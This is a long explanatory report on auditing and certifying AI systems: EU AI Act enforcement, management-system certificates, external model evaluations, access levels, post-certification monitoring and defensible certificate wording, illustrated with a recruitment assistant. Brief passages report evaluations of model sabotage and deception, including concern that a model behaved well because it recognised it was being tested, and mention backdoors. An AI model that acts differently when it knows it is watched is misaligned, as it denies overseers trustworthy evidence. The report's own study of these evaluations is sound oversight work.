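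None of this produces a certificate. If the Commission opens proceedings and finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by a decision, which it may reopen if the information was misleading or the risks change significantly. Such a decision would show only that the Commission found no grounds for a fine in the conduct it investigated, even if a developer advertised it as approval.

The Commission may also lack the staff to use its powers often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned budget and staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

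The Commission has begun by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter that objects that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them. The objection is fair, since developers also supply the answers to the Commission's questions.

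### Auditing the developer's procedures

An outside auditor can examine a developer's management practices, its safety claims, or its model's behaviour. Certification is most established for management practices. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk reviews and routines for correcting mistakes. An auditor checks whether these exist and whether staff follow them.

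The standard contains no test that a model must pass. Two developers could follow the same procedures, keep equally good records and obtain the same certificate, even if one's model gives dangerous medical advice far more often than the other's. Even when a rule requires every release to be tested, the developer chooses the test and the pass mark.

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) show in *CEDAR-42001* how much a "conforming" result can leave out. They broke the standard's clauses into 159 audit questions and applied them to a fictional operator of self-driving vehicles. For each answer, they recorded whether the operator conformed and how mature the practice was, such as whether anyone monitored and improved it. Of the answers, 89.9% were conforming, but only 34.3% of those reached what they call high assurance. Under other reasonable definitions of high assurance, that share ranged from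 22.4% to 46.2%.

The operator is fictional, so these figures do not estimate how real companies perform. The example shows that an organisation can satisfy a clause with a weak practice. Even the more detailed assessment covers only the audit records, and Surve and colleagues state that it does not replace technical tests of the system.

They also apply the method to an October 2023 accident in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over, as programmed, with the pedestrian still underneath. Remote staff could not intervene in time. In a management audit, auditors might have asked who reviewed the car's behaviour after collisions, and good review would have made the accident less likely. But only a test or a close study of the software could have shown that the car would move off with a person beneath it.

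A developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives the recruitment firm modest evidence that somebody will handle a reported fault properly, but it does not show how the model scores applicants.

### Auditing safety claims

An auditor can also check whether the evidence supports a claim the developer has published. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, did this in 2025 for Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage people's work. According to Brundage and colleagues, METR reviewed the company's methods, test results, deployment information and descriptions of the safeguards. Such a review can establish that an argument is sound if its premises are true. METR did not produce most of the evidence, so its conclusion depended on Anthropic reporting that evidence correctly.

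OpenAI invited a similar review in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Outside reviewers read drafts of the risk assessment, which covered attempts to train the model further for dangerous tasks, and sent criticisms and recommendations. They could say whether OpenAI's method was reasonable, but this wouldn't establish that the released model was safe, because a determined user might find something the tests missed.

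Auditors can be particularly useful when a developer withholds part of a document. METR once read the full version of a redacted safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable, without revealing any secrets. Readers could not have checked this themselves.

Many safety claims are too vague to audit. Brundage and colleagues complain that developers often say little about how effective their safeguards should be, so an auditor has nothing definite to confirm. A developer that claims "robust protection against misuse" should first have to state which kinds of misuse it means, by whom, and how often the protection fails.

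### Auditing the model's behaviour

Auditors of the recruitment assistant can list the kinds of CV it will receive and estimate how often it fails on each. Nobody can do this for a model that writes poetry for one customer and controls software for another. An overall failure rate would depend almost entirely on which tasks the tester chose. Most outside evaluators therefore test what the model can do, such as whether it can help an amateur make a weapon, and increasingly whether it tends to deceive people.

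An auditor who verifies one success has shown that the model can do the task. Failing to find an ability is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, since a better tester with more time might have succeeded. Results are also harder to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, found low rates of it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites this concern as a reason to give evaluators fuller records of the developer's own tests.

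In the April case study, the UK AI Security Institute found no sabotage but attached a similar caution to that finding. A buyer who reads only "no sabotage found" misses the caution, which is the more important part of such a result.

Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit result about one model can mislead people about its developer. For example, the auditor may examine a well-behaved public product while employees use an experimental version with wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess primarily the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and internal decisions.

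Assessing the whole company is sensible for a government worried about model theft or a dangerous internal project. It is less useful to the recruitment firm, which needs to know about one model with one set of instructions. The firm would still have to test its own product, even if the conclusion about the company were favourable.

### What access lets an auditor conclude

The conclusions open to an auditor depend on what the developer lets them see. The table combines the main kinds of access.

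| Access | What the auditor can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product answers test questions | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Private interface with safeguards off | What a user might achieve by getting around them | Behaviour that only unusual inputs would trigger |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it refused a task or was unable to do it | Reasoning that the model does not write down |
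| Weights and internal activity | Hidden abilities that ordinary questions miss | How customers use the model |
| Usage records | The real context mix and failures in use | Uses that nobody has tried yet |
| Staff and internal documents | Whether employees follow the stated policy | Anything that staff conceal or do not know |

Charnock and colleagues divide evaluators' technical access into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word, and lets them train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets them inspect and change the model's internal activity directly.

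Each further level of access improves the evidence. Word probabilities give a more precise estimate from fewer samples. Further training can bring out a dangerous ability that the model had learned to withhold, so the evaluator gets a better idea of the worst case. Direct inspection can help find backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), which black-box tests detect unreliably. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

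Developers have reason to be cautious about giving auditors access. Researchers have worked out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, and a leaked list of successful attacks would help criminals. Charnock and colleagues answer that evaluators can work on the developer's premises or through a controlled interface, so the weights never leave its servers. Accountants and inspectors in other industries already handle secrets under similar rules.

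Their levels do not include records of ordinary use. This is reasonable for tests of dangerous abilities, where a single success shows that the model has the ability. But an auditor who wants to state how often a model fails needs those records, because the failure rate depends on the mix of contexts in which people use the model. Since the records contain private conversations, the auditor might have a program count the relevant cases inside the developer's systems and take away only the totals.

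In practice, auditors have had limited access. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that, to their knowledge, METR and Apollo had received interface-level access for testing, the models' reasoning, versions trained without refusals, some internal documents, one staff interview and private assurances on specific points. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. An auditor may repeat such an assurance but should attribute it to the developer, because the auditor has not verified it.

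Outside evaluators also struggle to establish which model they are testing. Developers sometimes replace a model during an evaluation, or substitute a weaker version when their servers are busy, without telling anyone. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical fingerprints of the tested and released models, which would catch the kind of substitution that PIP's certifier missed.

### Time

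The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

Evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses in a week, but three weeks is rarely enough to design new tests, build the software a model needs for a long task, or repeat a run that failed for technical reasons. As a result, they may report that a model cannot do something when their own software was at fault. Extra documents also help little if evaluators don't have time to read them.

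A longer evaluation creates a different problem, because the developer may keep changing the model until release. SecureBio had three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra, which gave it time for a retest but was also long enough for its first results to go out of date. The developer could give evaluators an early version for most of the period and reserve the last few days for repeating the important tests on the final version.

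### Independence and the right to publish

No law obliges most developers to let METR or Apollo evaluate their models. Evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access to the next model and sometimes for money, and the contracts are usually confidential. Brundage and colleagues point out that this pressures evaluators to soften their criticism, even if nobody asks them to. They recommend that evaluators disclose financial ties, work on standard terms and wait before moving between auditing a company and working for it.

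When evaluators need permission to publish, the published results can mislead readers even if every evaluator works honestly. Suppose five evaluators independently test a model that ought to fail, and each has a 5% chance of passing it by mistake. The chance that at least one passes it is about 23%. If the developer publishes only one passing report, readers will see a sound test at 95% confidence and cannot know about the other four.

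Evaluators should announce an evaluation before it starts and publish some result in every case, including when they decline to give an opinion, as one did for a frontier model. Some details should stay secret, since a published test soon becomes useless and a published attack may be dangerous. The developer should have a chance to correct factual errors, but should not be able to remove the conclusion, the stated limits of the evidence or the disclosure that an evaluation took place.

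### Graded levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit, and give a sample conclusion for each level.

| Level | Time and access | Sample conclusion, in short | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, through an interface, with some internal information | No sign that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
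| 2, moderate | Months, with some access to internals, documents and staff | The developer's tests are repeatable and it followed its release rule | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring equipment |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | The developer keeps to agreed restrictions even if it tries to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

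They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that the first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, the second $1 million or more, and the others several million a year. They consider the first level achievable now and want every leading developer to meet it. The second is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

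At the first two levels, an auditor can catch mistakes, careless work and gaps between policy and practice, but has to assume that the developer is not actively lying. A reader who suspects the developer of lying should give these audits little weight. They are still worth having, because careless work is probably much more common than organised deception.

The sample conclusion for the first level begins with the three weeks and the type of access, then continues, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The opening details limit the conclusion to what the auditor found under those conditions. Without them, it would be close to a guarantee.

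The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, which may be unfavourable. An auditor could find at level 3 that a developer's safeguards are terrible. A developer that advertised a "level 3 audit" would invite the same misreading as Common Criteria's levels. These levels also differ from Charnock and colleagues' three levels, which describe only access.

Several of the proposal's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or certify products and would gain from more auditing. The proposal's estimates of cost and readiness therefore deserve some caution. The limits it attaches to each level are more credible, because they make auditing harder to sell.

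### The United States

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In the accord, "super intelligence" means AI in general. On 3 December the White House announced dates for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (listed in Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

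| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The companies only have to hire the auditors by the end of the year, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor also needs requirements to check against, but the minimum standards may not exist until a month after the auditor starts. The companies will apparently write those standards themselves, so one company's auditor may apply a much easier test than another's.

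The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a statement that commits the companies to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The statement does not specify terms for access, independence or publication. An auditor who reads internal reports twice a year and one who tests every model before release could both fit this description. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. If it does, those three terms would be the most important to add.

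State laws have relied more on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how much outside evaluators took part in applying it. It also forbids developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow the framework. The law as signed does not require an audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

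Brundage and colleagues compare risk categories and find that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover information security fully and misuse and unintended behaviour partly. Neither law covers harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. An auditor who checks a developer against these laws could therefore find full compliance without assessing whether the model encourages self-harm. New York City's rule on hiring tools does require an outside audit, but it applies to products such as the recruitment assistant, not to the model inside it.

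### Auditors paid by the developer

One reason to use private auditors is that governments find it hard to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models, whereas a private firm can pay market salaries and expand when demand grows. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditing keeps any single institution from controlling all oversight of AI. When developers pay for audits, the cost also falls on the companies that create the risk, and auditors can get access by contract without waiting for a new law. Companies in many industries already pay for financial audits and product tests that outsiders find useful.

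The case against letting developers pay their auditors is that an auditor who disappoints the client may lose the next contract. Enron and Wirecard both passed audits by firms they paid, and PIP paid the certifier of its implants. The danger is greater with AI because there are so few large developers that an auditor could lose much of its business by losing one client. Vague criteria make matters worse because they let an auditor please the client without saying anything false.

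An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who pays an auditor matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far fewer false passes than auditors whom the factories chose and paid as usual, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, payment alone may not explain the results. The safety of a language model is harder to measure than smoke, and vaguer measurements give an auditor more freedom to favour the client, so the problem is unlikely to be smaller for AI.

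Brundage and colleagues list insurers, levies on the industry and funds run by a regulator as other sources of money. They don't recommend one over the others because the evidence is limited, but their third level already requires that someone other than the developer pay. Insurers would have a reason to want accurate audits, since they would lose money if an audit missed a serious risk, but they would care less about harms that nobody can sue over.

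A levy seems the best of these funding options for the largest developers, with a public body choosing the auditor and setting the minimum criteria. Private specialists could still do the work. Until such a scheme exists, an auditor paid by the developer can credibly attest to facts that another team could check, such as whether a test gives the same result when repeated or whether the released model matches the tested one. The developer's payment is a bigger problem for judgements such as "the remaining risk is acceptable", because a later check can't easily show that the auditor was too generous.

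## Changes, monitoring and withdrawal after a certificate is issued

Every test or audit describes a system as it was when the test or audit was carried out. The recruitment assistant will change afterwards, because its provider, the developer of its model and the employers who use it can each alter it. Applicants can also change the input it receives. Some of these changes make a certificate false without anyone at the firm noticing.

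### Which changes need a new assessment

The AI Act treats a high-risk system as a new system after a substantial modification, and the provider must then repeat the conformity assessment. A change after sale is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

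Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies this definition to a retailer's recruitment tool. If the retailer starts using the tool to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. Schnurr finds other cases ambiguous, such as extending the tool from entry-level jobs to all jobs, retraining it on the past year's applications, or adjusting its scoring weights in the vendor's settings. The Commission is still preparing guidelines on these questions.

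The table applies the same reasoning to the recruitment assistant.

| Change | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The firm adopts a new version of the model | Substantial, unless the first assessment planned and assessed the switch | Any result could change |
| The firm edits its instructions | Depends on a retest | Even one sentence can affect bias |
| The firm adds web search | Substantial, unless planned | The assistant could use information about applicants that nobody tested |
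| An employer changes the selection criteria within the permitted range | Planned | The description allows it, and the tests should have covered the range |
| An employer uses the assistant for promotions | Substantial, and the employer becomes the provider | The purpose is different |
| An employer uses it for warehouse jobs | Unclear | The use is still recruitment, but the firm assessed only office jobs |
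| More applicants send two-column CVs | Monitoring | The context mix has changed, but the system has not |

The firm often can't tell whether a change affects compliance until it has tested the changed system. The legal definition requires that compliance "is affected", but the European Commission's *Recital 128* includes any change that "may affect" it, such as a new software architecture. A recital only helps to interpret the law, but the firm would be wise to follow the broader wording. It should run the old and new versions on the same CVs before release and keep the results, even if it decides the change is minor.

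Article 43(4) exempts some changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation. But the text published by the European Commission limits this exemption to systems that "continue to learn" after sale. Recital 128 explains that this means adapting automatically. The recruitment assistant doesn't, because its model stays the same until somebody replaces it. Summaries such as VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026) leave out this limit, so a provider could easily miss it.

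The firm can still argue that a planned upgrade is not a substantial modification, since the definition covers only changes that were not foreseen or planned in the first assessment. Writing "we may update the model" in the file should not be enough, because nobody can assess an unspecified model.

A new assessment need not repeat everything. Schnurr cites the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on product rules, which lets a manufacturer reuse tests and documents for aspects that the modification does not affect. A firm that replaces the model can reuse little, since almost every test result depends on the model.

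deVadoss would count any change to the configuration as a substantial modification. As a reading of the law this seems too strict, because correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would then require a new conformity assessment. It is the right rule for a stated failure rate, which holds only for the configuration that produced it. The firm may therefore remain in conformity with the Act while its published figure lapses.

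### When a changed system is still the same system

The law's idea of a "new" system raises the philosophical question of how much a thing can change before it becomes something else. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) discusses a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease among older patients, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a feature that explains each result by describing what would have changed it. The hospital's engineers make further changes without the provider's oversight.

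Accuracy stays stable, but the explanations no longer help staff discuss a patient's case with the family. The provider insists it is the same system, while many clinicians want a full reassessment.

Ferrario draws on the philosophy of artefacts, which can identify a made object by its function and context rather than its parts. On this account, an AI system remains the same over time if it keeps the same function, "trustworthiness profile" (the commitments it must meet in its setting, such as accuracy and fairness) and "trustworthiness level" (how well it meets them overall). The new fairness constraints and explanations in the hospital altered the profile, so the hospital now has a different system unless the provider had planned for those changes.

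This test is better than comparing version numbers, and it detects a failure that accuracy figures miss. But requiring the same level is too strict for certification, because measured performance always varies a little. A single overall level can also hide a loss on one commitment, so a certifier should set a separate limit for each.

Ferrario also asks when two copies in use at the same time count as the same system. The hospital system's provider has sold licences to twelve institutions. If the system harms a patient at one of them, an authority has to decide whether the other eleven must act too. Ferrario finds no criterion in the Act for deciding this when a system is not part of a regulated product.

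The authority may not need a general criterion, because it can start from the specific fault. A defect in the recruitment assistant's text extractor affects every employer using that version. If one employer's vacancy text caused the fault, the authority only needs to look for employers with similar texts.

### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a medical device together with a plan for future changes to it. Congress gave it explicit power to authorise such plans in December 2022. The manufacturer needs no new authorisation for a later change that follows the plan. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI in medical devices divides such a plan into three parts. The last column of the table adapts them to the recruitment assistant.

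| Part of the plan | What it must contain | Example for a model upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | A later snapshot from the same developer, with the same instructions and tools |
| Modification protocol | The data, any retraining, the tests and pass marks, and the procedure for releasing the update | 1,600 fresh CVs, plus a test for each listed group; an upper bound below 5%; two weeks of scoring alongside the old version |
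| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others | Effects on each group and layout, including when the text extractor changes too |

The changes must also keep the device within its intended use. The FDA's approach covers both manual and automatic updates, so it is broader than the exemption in Article 43(4).

The main advantage of the US practice is that an outside authority reviews the pass marks before the manufacturer has any results. Under internal control, the recruitment firm would approve its own plan. The firm could at least date the plan and put it in the technical documentation before testing a new version, so that a market surveillance authority could later check whether the firm followed it.

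Such plans work best for small, repeated changes. Nobody can list the risks of a model that does not exist yet. A certifier might therefore accept a planned update from one snapshot to a similar one but require a full assessment for a new generation of the model.

Even a well-planned change can undermine another product's certificate. In an example from Schnurr, a hospital's risk-scoring system receives a routine update under a plan declared in advance, and its scores become more accurate for elderly patients. Other vendors' systems use those scores to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. Those vendors validated their systems with the old scores, so the alarms may get worse even though the alarm system hasn't changed. A change plan should therefore list the products that rely on the system's output and require the provider to warn their vendors.

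### Detecting a rise in failures

Article 72 of the Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system throughout its life to check that it still complies. The article does not specify how large a rise in failures the monitoring must detect, or how quickly.

One kind of monitor keeps a running score. Suppose it compares an acceptable failure rate of 5% with a suspected rate of 20%. The score starts at 1, and each failure multiplies it by 4 (20% divided by 5%), while each success multiplies it by about 0.84 (80% divided by 95%). An alarm goes off when the score reaches 20. If the true failure rate is 5% or lower, the chance of an alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs.

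If the true rate is 20%, the score takes about 20 cases on average to reach the alarm. A monitor designed to detect a rate of 8% takes about 370 cases when that is the true rate, because each failure multiplies its score by only 1.6. Real monitors are slower, since their designers don't know the new rate in advance.

deVadoss simulated a monitor of this general type on 2,000 runs of 2,000 cases each. Halfway through every run, the failure rate rose from 2% to either 20% or 8%. The monitor caught the rise to 20% every time, after 55 cases on average, by which time about 11 failures had occurred. It caught the rise to 8% in only 45.2% of runs, after an average of 490 cases. In the remaining runs the system handled 1,000 cases at 8%, well above the 5% limit, without an alarm.

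These figures are for judged cases, and the simulation assumes that every judgement is immediate and correct. If recruiters judge one application in ten, it takes 550 applications to produce 55 judged cases and 4,900 to produce 490. An employer that hires rarely might not receive that many before the next model update. The certifier should therefore ask how large a rise the monitoring can reliably detect, and after how many applications.

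Some checks can give earlier warning because they don't require anyone to judge an applicant. A program can count layouts every day and compare them with the declared context mix. The firm can also score a fixed set of CVs every night and investigate if the scores change. This would reveal that the model had changed, but not how often it fails on new applicants.

Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes a specification from ETSI, a European standards organisation, that makes such checks part of the assessment. A new assessment starts on a schedule, after a model update, or when the data drifts or performance looks abnormal. Software compares the evidence with preset thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. The provider can run the whole process itself or give an outside auditor access to the evidence.

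This suits a system that changes often, as long as the thresholds measure something that matters to applicants. But every new assessment gives an unacceptable system another chance to pass.

### Why repeated testing eventually passes a bad system

Suppose a version of the assistant has a failure rate of exactly 5%, which is just too high to qualify, and has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck. The chance that it passes at least one of 24 tests is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. An honest firm could end up taking this many tests by making a small edit after each failure, believing that the edit has solved the problem, and trying again.

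deVadoss compares three ways of budgeting for this error over 24 rounds, with a fresh 400-case test in each. A fixed budget allows a 5% chance of a wrong pass in every round. A halving budget allows 2.5% in the first round, 1.25% in the second and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. The third method, called alpha-investing, gives the firm an initial budget and lets it stake part of it on each test. The firm loses slightly more than the stake if the version fails and earns a bonus if it passes.

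In the simulation, each version has a 70% chance of being acceptable. Acceptable versions have a failure rate of 2%, and the others have a failure rate of exactly 5%.

| Budget | Acceptable versions that passed | Runs with at least one wrong pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 93.8% | 23.1% |
| Halving | 21.1% | 1.0% |
| Alpha-investing | 92.1% | 33.8% |

The halving budget prevents nearly all wrong passes, but it soon blocks acceptable versions too. In the first round, a version is allowed to fail on up to 11 of the 400 cases. By the fifteenth round the limit is 2, although an acceptable version fails on 8 on average. A test with 1,600 cases would largely solve this, because an acceptable version would still pass the fifteenth round more than nine times in ten.

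Alpha-investing does worse than the fixed budget in both columns. It does better when most versions are bad, because each failed test uses up part of its budget. If all 24 versions were unacceptable, it would guarantee at most a 5% chance of any wrong pass, compared with up to 71% for the fixed budget. A certifier who cannot trust firms to submit mostly good versions has a reason to prefer alpha-investing.

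For the recruitment assistant, halving with larger tests seems best, since extra test cases are cheap. Alpha-investing makes more sense where each case is expensive, as in medicine. In a second simulation, the bad versions had a failure rate of 8%, and almost none passed under any of the three budgets, so repeated testing is mainly a danger with systems close to the limit.

A firm could get around its budget by registering one assistant as several products. deVadoss would therefore set a single budget for the whole firm, which the firm could divide among its products. The certifier also needs a record of every attempt, including tests the firm failed with another certifier.

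### Narrowing a permission

When a system fails in one context, an authority can withdraw permission for that context alone. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways but let them continue on city streets.

Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

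The order narrowed the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars may drive themselves. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on location, speed, weather and fleet size among the department's enforcement tools. The department can also take away permits. Another company, Cruise, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly document.

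Waymo's overall safety record would not have revealed the problem, because a car can be much safer than human drivers on average and still drive into roadworks. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo had already issued a fix for this problem. It stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents and recalled 3,871 cars in June, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. By 30 July it had updated the software to handle closures better and was about to return to Bay Area freeways (Barmann 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). A DMV spokesperson stressed in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the November incidents came after these restrictions and corrective actions.

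This time, Potter reports, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo can gather evidence because it still tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. But "reliably" needs to be defined as a maximum failure rate. If the cars handled 300 closures without a mistake, their failure rate could still be as high as about 1% per closure, and a fleet that met 100 closures a day could drive into about one a day.

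Narrowing a permission works only if someone can enforce the boundary, as with a provider's excluded uses. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways because freeways are on the map. This boundary does not match the fault exactly, since city streets have roadworks too, but cars and workers are in more danger at freeway speeds.

If the recruitment assistant failed on two-column CVs, a program could detect those CVs and send them to a recruiter, and the certificate could remain valid for the rest. No program can detect AI-polished CVs, so a serious failure on them might require switching the assistant off.

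The AI Act allows a notified body to restrict, suspend or withdraw a certificate. No notified body has certified the recruitment assistant, so a market surveillance authority would have to restrict the product rather than a certificate.

### Expiry, incident reports and the fallback

An expiry date means somebody has to check the system again even if monitoring has found no problem. Under the Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for AI in a regulated product. The recruitment firm's own declaration has no expiry date. Even four years is a very long time for a system that changes this often.

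deVadoss would use expiry to define a legal standard of care. Under US negligence law, breaking a safety regulation can itself establish fault. If a regulation required the firm to file an expiry point, anyone harmed after that point could rely on the breach instead of proving that the firm had been careless. The same would apply if the firm ignored an alarm.

An aircraft's standard airworthiness certificate stays effective only while its maintenance follows the rules. An AI model's certificate could likewise lapse if the firm stopped monitoring the model.

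Article 73 of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by the recruitment assistant could qualify. Denying a strong applicant an interview because of a two-column CV probably would not, and the applicant would be unlikely to find out the reason. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that the assistant works well.

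To interpret incident counts, regulators also need to know how much a system is used. California's new rules require self-driving companies to report how far their vehicles travel, along with collisions, system failures and hard braking. The authority can then calculate rates and notice trouble before a serious crash. The equivalent for the assistant would be the number of applications in each context and the number of times recruiters overruled its ranking.

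Another problem with counting only the system's failures is that switching to the fallback always looks right. In deVadoss's simulation, the fallback has a failure rate of 1%. When the system's failure rate rises to 20%, switching after the alarm cuts the average number of failures per run from 219.9 to 40.6. But if each case handled by the fallback adds a loss equal to a fifth of a failure, switching raises the total loss from 219.9 to 229.4. Switching reduces the total loss only if the added loss per case is less than the difference between the two failure rates, here 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19 of a failure. If the system's failure rate rises only to 8%, the added loss must be less than 0.07 of a failure.

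This calculation adds the employer's costs to the applicants' losses as though the same people bore both. The expense of recruiters does not entitle an employer to keep discriminating. The calculation is more useful for choosing between lawful options, such as sending recruiters every CV or only the two-column ones.

Going back to an older version of the assistant costs less than paying people to read every CV, but the developer may have retired the old model. Current applications may also differ from those it was originally tested on, so it needs a new test before anyone relies on it. If the employer plans to fall back on people, it must still have enough trained recruiters. The certifier could ask the employer to fill one vacancy a year without the assistant, which would also provide new human judgements for the next test.

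## Which wordings of a certificate can be defended

A certificate can describe the same test results accurately or misleadingly. The table uses invented examples to compare six kinds of claim by the regulator's legal power to make them, the evidence for them and how readers are likely to understand them.

| Kind of claim | Sample sentence | Verdict | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate under stated conditions | "Under the conditions below, fewer than 5% of applicants who belong in the top 30 drop out of it." | Defensible | None, if the conditions appear beside the figure |
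| No worse than a named comparator | "The assistant is at least as good as a human recruiter." | Too vague | Name the recruiters, test both on the same applicants and give both failure rates |
| Compliance with a procedure | "The firm follows a certified process for responsible AI." | Possibly true, but misleading | "The firm retests the assistant before every update. We did not test its rankings." |
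| No dangerous capability found | "The model cannot help with cyberattacks." | Indefensible | "In 20 working days, with safeguards off, four testers got no useful help with a new cyberattack." |
| General trait | "The assistant is fair." | Indefensible | Replace the word with the result of a specific test |
| Universal | "The assistant will never invent a criminal conviction." | Indefensible for a language model | Make the claim about an ordinary program that checks the model's output |

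A private body may certify any of these wordings, so the choice between them rarely depends on legal power. But such a body may not write "EU-certified", however good the tests were.

Comparing the assistant with recruiters would give employers the information they want, but it needs a lot of data. If the assistant and the recruiters each miss 6% of strong applicants, showing that the assistant is no more than two percentage points worse takes about 2,200 judged applicants for each. The certificate should also give both rates. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) criticises an advertisement claiming that Lipitor cuts the risk of stroke "by nearly half". The risk over four years was 2.8% without the drug and 1.5% with it, a difference of only 1.3 percentage points. "Half as many mistakes as a recruiter", on its own, would mislead employers in the same way.

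Trait words fail partly because people disagree about what they mean. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, showed 12 people a Swiss label with four criteria. Eleven said the definition of "security" matched what they had in mind, but only two said this of "fair user interaction", which the label's designers defined as equal treatment of users and no discrimination in service or price based on their data.

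A universal claim needs a proof, because no number of tests covers every input. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a proof works. Engineers write both the system and the desired property, for example "every risk-averse customer gets a low-risk portfolio", as logical formulas. A solver then either shows that the property holds for every possible input or returns a counterexample. This takes a lot of computation, and it works only for properties that somebody can write as a formula, so it can't prove that a system is "never unfair".

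A simple filter against invented criminal convictions is much easier to verify than the model itself. The certificate should still say only that the filter blocks the word "conviction", since the model might write "served time in prison" instead.

### A specimen certificate

The certificate below is for the recruitment assistant, and its results are invented. Since the earlier tests, the firm has improved its software, which now sends two-column CVs to a recruiter without scoring them and removes descriptions of the employer's culture from the vacancy text. The full description of the system is in a public register.

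| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| What we certify | When the assistant scores English CVs for office vacancies, fewer than 5% of applicants who belong in its top 30 drop out of it. |
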